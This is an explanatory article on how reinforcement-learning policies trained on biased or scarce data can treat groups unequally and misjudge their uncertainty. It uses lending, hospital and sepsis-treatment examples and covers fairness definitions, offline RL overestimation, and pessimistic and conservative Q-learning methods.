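# Fairness and Uncertainty Failures in Reinforcement Learning from Biased or Limited Data

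## What is a learned decision policy, and what would make it fair and aware of its uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions from the consequences of earlier ones. The program tries actions, or learns from records of people's past actions, and arrives at a rule that earns as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that the program's designers assign to each outcome. Researchers have applied the method to choosing job applicants for interview, allocating vaccines and recommending products, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. A rule learned from skewed data can serve some groups of people worse than others. When data are scarce, the rule can also pick actions just as firmly where there is almost no evidence as where there is plenty.

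### A lender's policy

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models a lender's decisions on loan applications as a small reinforcement-learning problem. The state summarizes the lender's beliefs about an applicant in two numbers, α and β. They behave roughly like counts of loans repaid and loans defaulted, so the estimated chance of repayment is α/(α + β). The actions are to offer a loan or to deny it. The reward is the lender's expected profit, less a penalty for risk. A policy is a rule, learned from data, that assigns an action to every state. A crude policy would be to offer a loan whenever the estimated chance of repayment exceeds 75%.

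Actions also change the state. A repaid loan adds one to α, and a default adds one to β. In Wen and colleagues' model, a denial can also add to β, because a person refused by one lender may borrow from a more expensive one and become less able to repay anybody. A problem like this, with states, actions, rewards and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next, is called a Markov decision process.

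Since consequences arrive over time, the learner adds up rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on into a discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A customer who brings in 100 in each of three years yields, at γ = 0.9, a return of 100 + 90 + 81 = 271. At γ = 0 only the first 100 would count, and the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a learner myopic. The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards under a given policy π:

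V_π(s) = E[G | start in state s, follow π]

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest value, averaged over people's starting states. That value depends on whose rewards are counted. Wen and colleagues distinguish the lender's reward, which is profit, from the applicant's reward, which in their model is 1 for an offer and 0 for a denial. A policy can produce very high rewards for the lender and low rewards for applicants, which is why most definitions of fairness concern the applicants' rewards.

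A bandit is a simpler problem, in which each decision is separate and the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose. Lending is a bandit problem if each applicant applies only once and a denial has no later effects that matter, but it is a multi-step problem if denials make people poorer and they apply again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) treats bandits in which the learner first sees information about the case, such as a loan application, as single-step reinforcement learning. Some writers reserve the term "reinforcement learning" for multi-step problems, but the wider usage is common in textbooks.

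Learners also differ in where their data come from. An online learner makes decisions, observes the outcomes and adjusts. It can also explore, which means taking an action partly to learn its outcome, such as lending to a few people it would ordinarily refuse. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records, so it cannot explore. Jiang and Xie explain that this approach is appealing because nobody has a good simulator of patients, students or customers, so an online learner's early mistakes would affect real people.

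The drawback of learning from past records is that the result depends on the behaviour policy, meaning the people or system whose decisions produced those records. Here that would be the loan officers of earlier years. The records need coverage, which means they must contain the situations and actions that a new policy would meet or choose. The simplest version of this condition is that the behaviour policy sometimes took each action in every state where the new policy might take it. If the officers never lent to applicants without a bank account, the records contain no direct evidence of how such loans turn out.

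### Biased data and limited data

Data can mislead because they are biased or because there are too few of them, and the remedies differ. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) separates several kinds of bias by where they enter. Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a system ought to serve, so even perfectly accurate records can contain it. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job-market discrimination that raises women's actual credit risk. Whether a lender should correct for that is a judgement about values. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this judgement in its definition, under which historical bias exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive trait and in principle should not.

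Measurement bias comes from recording a stand-in for what we want to measure, such as arrests instead of crimes. Representation bias comes from a sample that does not resemble the population.

Data can also be limited without being biased. A random sample of applicants may include only forty people from a small community, or only a dozen loans of an unusual type. Collecting more data in the same way fixes this, but it does not correct a mismeasured outcome. Data are often both limited and biased, since a group that banks used to turn away will have few repayment records.

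Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the shortage of information in US consumer credit, using the files of 50 million people. On a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from those who don't, a widely used credit score performed 7 to 9% worse for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training separate models for each group barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the files, such as short histories and few accounts, explained roughly half of it. Blattner and Nelson call this "data bias", though they add that the noise need not push scores up or down on average. It is closer to a lack of information about each person, which persists however many people the database contains.

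Nor does size protect against bias. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, was about 4 points off. The error in a survey average breaks down exactly:

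error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n the sample, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. In a country of 250 million adults split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a sample of 250,000 with a ρ of 0.01 gives an error of about 16 points. The usual margin of error, which leaves out ρ, would be a fraction of a point.

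A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), agreed that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy but defended the Facebook survey as a tool for spotting trends and local differences. Bradley and colleagues' figures partly support that defense. The survey's ranking of states hardly matched the official one in March 2021 (a rank correlation of 0.31) but matched it much better by May (0.78), even though its national error had kept growing. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a larger sample didn't guarantee accuracy in India either, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents erred by 37% on average and one with 2,700 erred by 14%.

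A lender's records resemble the Facebook survey more than a random sample, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they approved. This problem is known as selective labels.

### What "fair" could mean

Group fairness requires decisions, errors or outcomes to be similar across groups such as races or sexes. D = 1 means the applicant receives an offer, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Z is the applicant's group, 0 or 1.

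Equal decision rates, also called demographic parity, requires lenders to make offers to both groups at the same rate:

Pr(D = 1 | Z = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | Z = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed looking only at people who would repay. Equal opportunity requires that they have the same chance of an offer whichever group they belong to:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1)

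Both definitions concern a single round of decisions. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) rewrites each as a ratio, the loans a group receives divided by its demand for them, in order to carry them over to repeated decisions. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, compare long-run results directly. With J₀ and J₁ for the expected discounted return of each group, they require the gap to stay within a tolerance ε:

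|J₀ − J₁| ≤ ε

The last definition drops equality and asks for the policy that is best for whichever group does worst:

choose π to maximise min(J₀, J₁)

Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this max-min rule is a special case of a weighted sum of the groups' returns, sorted from worst to best. Putting all the weight on the worst return gives max-min, and spreading the weight gives milder versions.

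These aims can conflict. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in one group and 50 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight offers loans to exactly those 130 people. That satisfies equal opportunity, but the offer rates are 80% and 50%. To equalise them, the lender must refuse people who would repay, lend to people who would default, or do both. A lender could also offer loans at equal rates while choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. Hardt and colleagues note that this can arise naturally when one group has little training data.

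A policy cannot always equalize returns between groups. Chi and colleagues describe two groups that start in different states, one rewarding and one not, with no action leading from either state to the other, so no policy can close the gap. Where a policy can equalize returns, it may do so by making both groups worse off. If one policy gives the groups returns of 10 and 6 and the only alternative gives 5 and 5, strict equality selects the second, while maximizing the lower return (max-min) selects the first. Short-term and long-term fairness may also conflict, although *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds conditions under which they are compatible.

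### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Two applicants in the lender's files each have an estimated 80% chance of repaying. One has a short record (α = 8, β = 2) and the other a long one (α = 80, β = 20), so the standard deviation around the estimate is about 12 percentage points for the first and 4 for the second. This spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data are added. Irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty would remain even if the lender knew the true chance exactly, because a borrower with a true 80% chance of repaying still has a 20% chance of defaulting.

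Adding data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose all the lender's records concern salaried applicants, and a hidden fact determines whether self-employed applicants repay but has no bearing on salaried ones. A million more salaried records would not change the uncertainty about self-employed applicants. With noiseless outcomes, one loan to a self-employed applicant removes it. With noisier outcomes and few relevant records, the number of records required grows in inverse proportion to the relevant share. If one record in 10,000 concerns the self-employed, the lender needs thousands of records before the uncertainty changes much. The data have to be of the right kind, and for a small or long-excluded group they often are not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024)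 proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a definition based on the decision at stake, but the older terms remain in general use.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a lender forecasts a 70% chance of repayment for each of 100 applicants and 70 of them repay, the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose 80 of the applicants belong to a majority group, of whom 60 repay, and 20 belong to a minority group, of whom 10 repay. The true rates are 75% and 50%, so the forecast is 5 percentage points too low for the majority and 20 points too high for the minority. Checking calibration within each group would expose this, but it would not settle whether the forecasts are fair because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, a score that is calibrated within each group does not in general give the groups equal error rates. A lender who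 assigns everyone the overall average repayment rate is also calibrated, but cannot tell one applicant from another.

A policy's output does not show this uncertainty. Under the 75% rule, the applicant with the short record and the applicant with the long one both get the same output, "offer". Some policies randomise, offering a loan in a given state nine times out of ten, but that 90% is how often the policy takes the action and doesn't measure how likely the action is to be right. To take account of uncertainty, a system has to keep a measure of it alongside the estimate, such as the width of an interval, and use that measure when deciding what to do. A wide interval might send the application to a human officer or prompt a small trial loan. It might also lower the action's score, an approach called pessimism.

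### How the field began

The first paper on fair bandits, *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), addressed fairness and uncertainty together. It required that a learner never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still finding out who is better. The best possible policy already meets this requirement, but the requirement slows learning because the learner must treat applicants alike until it has enough evidence to tell them apart. The paper also linked fair learning closely to an existing model in which an algorithm may answer "I don't know". *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016, published in 2017) extended the requirement to long-term reward and multi-step problems, and proved that in its exact form it can make learning impractically slow. Both papers compare individual choices. Wen and colleagues (2019)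 and Chi and colleagues (2021) later used group definitions of fairness borrowed from ordinary prediction. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) divided the research into fairness between social groups and fairness in allocating technical resources such as network bandwidth. In 2024, Reuel and Ma judged that understanding of the subject was still at an early stage. The gaps they listed included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

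## Why can maximising average reward leave some groups worse off?

Training searches for the policy with the highest value averaged over people, and an average can rise while one group's results fall. Write p₁ for the first group's share of the data and J₁(π) for its average return under policy π, and likewise for the other groups. The quantity that training maximises is then

J(π) = p₁J₁(π) + p₂J₂(π) + … + p_kJ_k(π)

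The formula is the ordinary average with people sorted into groups first. Mandal (2026) writes the value of a treatment policy this way in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, weighting each group by its share of the records. With shares of 90% and 10%, a change that gives the large group one more point of return raises the average as long as the small group loses fewer than nine points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns automated scoring of English learners' answers, shows that each group's influence on a training step is also proportional to its share of the sample.

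In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) call the result representation disparity, meaning that average loss is low but loss for a small group is high. They add that the disparity can grow with repeated training, because users who get poor results leave, their group's share of users shrinks, and the group has even less weight in the next round.

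Maximising average reward can leave a group that makes up a small share of the population worse off when groups need different actions and one rule must serve them all. If the same action is best for everyone, the group's small share does it no harm.

### Two treatments, one rule

Suppose a hospital must choose one of two treatments for all its patients. The first two columns give each group's cure rate, and the last two give the overall cure rate for two possible sizes of group B.

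| | Group A | Group B | Overall, if B is 10% | Overall, if B is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 40% | 76% | 68% |
| Treatment 2 | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 73.5% |

The 76%, for instance, is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40. If q is group B's share, treatment 1 cures (80 − 40q)% of patients and treatment 2 cures (75 − 5q)%. Treatment 1 has the higher average when q is below 1/7, or about 14%, and treatment 2 does when q is above that.

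Now suppose B makes up 10% of the records, so the learner picks treatment 1. Whether that choice is a mistake depends on who the patients are.

If group B really is 10% of patients, the learner is correct that treatment 1 maximises average reward. Among 1,000 patients, treatment 1 cures 45 more people in group A and 30 fewer in group B than treatment 2, a net gain of 15. More data would only strengthen the evidence for this choice. Anyone who objects to it has to propose a different objective, such as the max-min rule, which selects treatment 2 because the cure rate in the worse-off group is 70%, compared with 40% under treatment 1.

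If group B makes up 30% of patients but only 10% of the records, treatment 1 is the wrong choice even for maximising the average. Among 1,000 patients, it cures 35 more people in group A than treatment 2 does but 90 fewer in group B, a net loss of 55. Weighting each B record by 3 (0.30/0.10) and each A record by about 0.78 (0.70/0.90) restores the right shares, and the learner then switches to treatment 2 without any fairness requirement.

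These two problems are easy to confuse when testing a remedy. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) starts from the same shares, 10% of the data and 30% of the population, and shows that a fairness constraint can seem to improve accuracy because it happens to offset incorrect weights. In one experiment on predicting income, women made up 5% of the training data but half of the target population. A constraint requiring equal decision rates raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. Correcting the shares instead raised it to 77.5%, so the constraint was 1.3 points less accurate than correct weighting. The experiment involved predictions rather than treatment decisions, but the average has the same form.

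Reweighting also has limits. With 500 records, of which women supplied 1%, full correction gives five people half the total weight. In that test, accuracy was 81.3% with full correction, 82.3% with partial correction and 82.1% with none, and the fully corrected results varied much more from run to run. Reweighting also requires knowing each group's true share of the population. When the shares are unknown, Mandal proposes choosing the policy with the best worst-case result over a range of possible shares. If B could be anywhere from 5% to 30% of patients, treatment 1 might cure as few as 68% and treatment 2 would cure at least 73.5%, so this method picks treatment 2. The choice of shares matters most when groups fare very differently under a policy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives this for prediction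 errors, and it also holds in this example: as B's share rises from 10% to 30%, treatment 1's cure rate falls by 8 points and treatment 2's by only 1.

Sampling each group in proportion to its size may not be ideal either. *Representation Matters* (2021) finds that, if error falls with sample size in the same way for every group, minimising the average error requires more than a proportional share of minority records, because an extra record adds more information about a small group than about a large one. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out that when one model serves two groups with different characteristics, the same error in the model can reduce accuracy more for one group than for the other.

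### A reward that measures the wrong thing

Reweighting assumes that the B patients in the records resemble B patients in general and that the records describe their outcomes correctly. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) describes a case where the first assumption fails because the data omit many of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes. A model trained on such data will mostly predict bad outcomes for that group.

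The second assumption fails under measurement bias, when the reward measures outcomes less accurately for one group than another. In the hospital example, suppose B is at its true 30% and the reward is a recorded cure, which requires a follow-up visit. Everyone in group A comes back, but only a third of the cured patients in group B do. Treatment 1 now scores 56 + 4 = 60 and treatment 2 scores 52.5 + 7 = 59.5, so the learner picks treatment 1. Missing two thirds of a group's cures has the same effect on the average as giving the group a third of its weight. Checking that the sample has the right proportions would not reveal the problem.

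An error that differs between treatments does more damage. Suppose the hospital judges success by a blood test, and treatment 1 improves the test result in 75% of group B patients but cures only 40%. Treatment 1 then looks better for group B than treatment 2, at 75% to 70%. Both the max-min rule and a policy trained on group B alone would choose treatment 1.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because studies that use stand-ins seldom check them separately for each group. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, built a reward for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from deaths and blood-pressure limits. For example, their model receives a penalty when mean arterial pressure drops below 60 mmHg and a reward when it is between 60 and 80. They did not examine whether those limits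 track recovery equally well in men and women or across ethnic groups. The harm is plausible, but so far it has only been inferred from the mechanism.

### Copying unequal treatment

Imitation learning trains a policy on what experts did, without taking account of how patients fared. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, scores a policy by how closely it matches the experts' actions. If doctors gave a drug to 60% of men and 40% of equally ill women, a policy that reproduces those percentages matches them perfectly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the experts' actions. It usually assumes that the experts acted almost optimally, so a habit of undertreating some patients can end up in the inferred reward as if it were a clinical goal. A policy trained on outcomes can depart further from past practice, but only where the records cover the alternatives. *Bias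 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of healthcare applications, warns that policies trained on health records can propagate existing bias in care.

Jeong and colleagues tried to detect unequal care by training models to imitate clinicians. Their method trains a model on how clinicians treated one group of sepsis patients, applies it to another group, and compares the treatments it predicts with those the second group received. A large difference would suggest that clinicians treat similar patients differently. They used 9,306 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from the public MIMIC-IV database, and records of 54,594 patients from the Mass General Brigham hospital network. The actions were 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

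Jeong and colleagues left measuring the distance between groups to future work. Their cloned policy predicted clinicians' choices fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a plot of treatment over time, women generally received less vasopressor than men but similar amounts of fluid until late in treatment, and treatment patterns also differed by race. A simple plot can't separate unequal care from differences in illness or body size.

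Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did compare groups, using the same public database. They inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions, removed the half of patient histories that departed furthest from the consensus, and inferred the reward again. Then they calculated how much reward each group lost because its actual care differed from the consensus. Among 4,488 patients with low blood pressure, Black patients lost more than White patients, by 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). Among 6,224 sepsis patients, no group difference was significant. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for individual judgement.

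I would not lean heavily on the 0.0098.

The difference is small, there were only 349 Black patients, and the histories the method removed were no more likely to end with the patient dying in hospital. Correct care is also defined by the clinicians' own consensus, so a bias that most of them shared would count as correct.

Equalising a policy's errors has the same weakness if the errors are measured against past decisions. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) trained a policy to predict clinicians' sepsis treatment and found a gap of 0.05 (± 0.03) between men and women on a measure of unequal errors. A fairness penalty cut the gap to 0.00, while accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.81. A policy that copies clinicians equally accurately for both sexes can still reproduce any difference in how the clinicians treated men and women.

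### Prescription reminders and the gap between groups

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, measured how the gap between groups changes when a learner maximises average reward from past records. Their main case is a system that chooses one of twelve times to remind patients to collect a prescription. The reward is whether the patient picks up the medicine, and the dataset has 320,120 records.

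In the records, 73% of women and 69% of men did so. A policy trained only to raise the average brought the estimated rates to 80% and 73%. Both sexes gained, but the gap grew from 4 points to 7. Guo and colleagues then added the same kind of limit as Chi and colleagues, keeping the gap within a tolerance ε:

maximise V(π) subject to F(π) ≤ ε

Here V(π) is the average reward and F(π) is the gap between the two groups' averages. If ε were set to the gap already in the records, the policy would not be allowed to widen it. During training, the algorithm gives the rewards of the group that is behind a weight above one and those of the group ahead a weight below one, and adjusts these weights until the gap is acceptable. Under this constraint, the estimated pickup rates were 79% for women and 75% for men, returning the gap to 4 points.

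These rates are estimates from old records, not trial results, and collecting a prescription is only a proxy for better health.

Guo and colleagues also converted three public prediction datasets into bandit problems, in which the learner earns a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. The datasets cover drug use (1,876 people), income (48,759) and student grades (2,392). The table gives results for records generated by choosing actions at random.

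| Data and groups | Tolerance ε | Gap in records | Gap, no constraint | Gap, with constraint | Average reward, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.526 → 0.521 |
| Drug use, by sex | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.470 → 0.489 |
| Income, by sex | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.165 | 0.061 | 0.792 → 0.801 |
| Income, by race | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.805 → 0.798 |
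| Grades, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.611 → 0.612 |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the labels for sex and race in the income data. The labels here follow the paper's other tables.)

The constraint reduced average reward only slightly, but in three of the five rows the remaining gap still exceeded the tolerance. The growth from the "records" column is also less dramatic than it looks, because random guesses among four labels are right about a quarter of the time for everyone, so the gap had to start near zero. When the old policy instead took one fixed action 90% of the time, unconstrained training reduced the gap by education in the drug data from 0.131 to 0.072. Maximising the average can therefore widen a gap but does not always do so.

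A small gap can also come with poor performance. In the first row of the table, RobinHood, an earlier algorithm that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, had a gap of 0.024, but its average reward was 0.137, which is worse than guessing.

### What if the policy can use group membership?

In the hospital example, doctors could give treatment 1 to group A and treatment 2 to group B. This would cure 79% of patients if B were 10% of them and 77% if B were 30%, more than giving either treatment to everyone. When each group can have its own policy, the average reward is a sum of separate terms, so the learner can maximise each one alone and the groups' shares of the population no longer affect the choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) sets up its problem with a policy for each group, though its method also allows a single policy where one is required.

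The reply is correct, but treating groups separately does not guarantee equality. Cure rates of 80% and 70% are further apart than the 75% and 70% under treatment 2, even though nobody is worse off. Guo and colleagues' policies took group membership as an input, and the gaps still grew. Separate treatment also depends on conditions that often do not hold.

A policy for group B has to learn mostly from group B's data, which may be limited. With 20 patients on each treatment and true cure rates of 40% and 70%, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the better treatment will usually stand out. If the true rates were 70% and 75%, the worse treatment would come out ahead about three times in ten. Mandal's analysis, which fits separate outcome models for each group, similarly finds that when the models learn at the same rate, the smallest groups account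 for most of the error from limited data, so the designer should collect more records from them. Pooling the groups' data reduces the noise but lets the majority shape the result again.

The law can rule out separate policies for different groups even where the data would support them. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a lender generally can't use one approval rule for men and another for women. In other cases, the records don't include group membership.

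Scarcity is a different obstacle, because what one group receives is no longer available to another. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) simulates an agent that moves between locations, each of which benefits a particular group. The agent earns the highest total reward by going to a location that benefits group 2 and staying there. Guaranteeing every group a minimum reward lowered the total, and raising the minimum lowered it further. In a simulation in *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), each decision applies to 100 people in five overlapping groups, and the reward-maximising policy always picks the best option for the largest group. Both simulations were built to include this conflict, so neither shows how common it is.

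When resources are scarce, using group membership can even leave a group worse off than ignoring it would. Suppose a hospital has 70 patients in group A and 30 in group B, and enough nurses to make follow-up calls to 50 of them. A call raises the chance of a cure by 10 points in group A and 8 points in group B. A policy that uses each patient's group to maximise average reward gives all 50 calls to group A, which produces 5 extra cures on average. Calling patients at random would produce 4.7 on average, and about 15 of the calls would go to group B.

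## Why do policies trained on little data misjudge what they know?

When a learner estimates the value of several actions from limited records and picks the highest estimate, that estimate is usually too high. Even if every estimate is right on average, picking the highest favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the effect with a bandit problem in which rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n records has a standard error of 1/√n.

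If ten actions are equally good and their rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the best-looking action exceeds its true value by about 1.54/√n on average, where n is the number of records per action. The 1.54 is the average maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The overestimate is about 0.05 with 1,000 records per action and 0.31 with 25.

An action with few records can also look best by chance. If nine of the actions have 1,000 records each and the tenth has 25, the tenth looks best about 41% of the time, although it is no better than the others. When it does, its estimate is about 0.19 too high. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same data.

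The inflation can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose group A has 1,000 records per action and group B has 25. If both groups truly do equally well, the learner's own figures will still show B ahead by 0.26 on average.

### How the error spreads

In a multi-step problem, the learner estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, does this by repeating the Bellman update on the recorded steps:

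Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over actions a′

Here r is the recorded reward and s′ is the state that followed. In practice the learner averages the right-hand side over many records. Because the update takes a maximum, an overestimate in s′ passes into the estimate for s. The update for the state before s also takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so it passes this error further back along with any new one.

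Suppose a problem has three steps and γ = 0.9. Each step has ten equally good actions, all leading to the same next state, and the data contain 25 records per action. The learner overestimates the value of the last state by 0.31, the one before it by about 0.6 and the first by about 0.8. With more and more steps, the error in the first state would approach 3.

The maximum also covers actions that nobody took in s′. A neural network still assigns them values by extrapolating from its training data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting errors extrapolation error and note that they can be arbitrarily large where similar data are missing. The errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum favors overestimates. An online learner would try the overrated action, get less reward than predicted and correct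 its estimate, but an offline learner can't do this because it can't collect new data.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical records, which were generated while one of the copies controlled the robot. The copy that did not control the robot did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million recorded steps of an expert controller. It soon began choosing different actions from the expert's, and its value estimates grew without limit. The records did not help because they contained little about the actions the algorithm now chose.

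Learners that build a predictive model of their surroundings have the same weakness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once training searches it for high predicted returns.

### Pessimism and what it guarantees

Pessimism replaces each estimate with a lower bound. Jiang and Xie give a short proof of why this works in a bandit problem. Write R(a) for an action's true average reward and L(a) for a lower bound on it. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound, which the learner picks. Then

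R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*)

The loss from picking â, R(a*) − R(â), is therefore at most R(a*) − L(a*). This bound depends only on how far the learner underrates the best action, even when the evidence about the other actions is poor.

In the ten-action example, a penalty of three standard errors gives bounds that all hold at once about 97% of the time. When they do, the loss is at most 0.19 if the best action has 1,000 records, even if the other nine have only a handful. If the best action has only 25 records, the loss could be as high as 1.2.

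Jin and colleagues extend the idea to multi-step problems with pessimistic value iteration. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, subtracting a penalty Γ at each step h:

Q_h(s, a) ← estimated average of [r + V_{h+1}(s′)] − Γ_h(s, a)

V_h(s) = max Q_h(s, a), over actions a

The penalty must exceed the estimation error for every state and action with high probability. When each state-action pair has its own count n of appearances in the data, one formula for the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant the designer chooses. Online learners often add such a term to encourage exploration, but *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends subtracting it in medical uses so that decisions focus on treatments supported by scientific evidence.

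The guarantee for a person who starts in state x is

loss(x) ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ_h(s_h, a_h) along the best policy's path from x

The bound for a pessimistic learner depends only on the best policy's path, so the records need to cover what that policy would do but can be thin elsewhere. Theorists call this single-policy coverage. Without the pessimistic penalty, the usual guarantees need all-policy coverage, meaning enough data on whatever any candidate policy might do. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that this is demanding in the game of Go, where some policy can reach almost any position. If the records don't cover the best policy, a pessimistic learner can still do about as well as the best policy they do cover.

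Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data this takes. For a problem with S states, the number of records required to get within ε of the best return grows in proportion to

S × C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Here C measures the mismatch between the best policy and the records. In its basic form, it is the largest ratio of how often a state-action pair would occur under the best policy to how often it occurs in the records. If a pair would occur 20% of the time under the best policy but makes up 1% of the records, C is at least 20. Li and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with fewer records in the worst case. If the records lack a pair that would occur under the best policy, C is infinite, and Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes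 that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network that handles millions of distinct states has no simple count n for each one. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the need for counts by adding a term to the training error:

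α × (average Q of the actions the new policy favours − average Q of the actions in the records)

Training makes this term small, which lowers the estimated values of actions that look good but aren't in the records and raises those of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is below its true value with high probability. The estimated values of individual actions that are common in the records can still be too high.

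In tests on simulated robots, the method helped most when the records mixed good and bad behaviour. On one running task with a mixture of random and expert records, it scored 92.5, compared with 1.3 for behavioural cloning. With expert records alone, cloning scored slightly higher, 107.0 to 104.8.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the added term amounts to a penalty for departing from past practice. In each state, the penalty is α/(1 − γ) times

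D = Σ π(a) × (π(a)/b(a) − 1), summed over actions

where π(a) is how often the new policy takes action a and b(a) is how often the behaviour policy took it. D is zero for a policy that copies past practice exactly.

If past practice was unequal, this penalty tends to preserve the inequality. Take the earlier example of doctors who gave a drug to 60% of men and 40% of equally ill women, and suppose the drug raises the average reward by Δ for both. In a one-step problem (γ = 0), the penalised objective is highest when the policy gives the drug with probability

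p = b + b(1 − b)Δ/(2α)

Since b(1 − b) is 0.24 for both sexes, the policy raises both rates by the same amount. If Δ equals α, men get the drug 72% of the time and women 52%, so the 20-point gap remains. It disappears only when Δ reaches five times α and everyone gets the drug. With more records, a smaller α is enough for the lower bound, so a designer could weaken this pull. These figures are calculated from Kumar and colleagues' formula, which they did not test on groups of people.

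### What pessimism can cost people with few records

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration applies to each starting state separately, so it is weaker for people whose situations are rare in the records. If the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparable records, the bound is about four times as loose for someone with 25 such records at each step as for someone with 400.

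Suppose two loan applicants each have an estimated 60% chance of repaying. One estimate comes from 400 past borrowers with similar files and the other from 25. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 55% for the first applicant and 41% for the second. A lender that requires the lower end to be above 50% accepts only the first. Under this rule, applicants with 400 comparable borrowers need an estimated repayment rate of about 55%, while those with 25 need about 68%.

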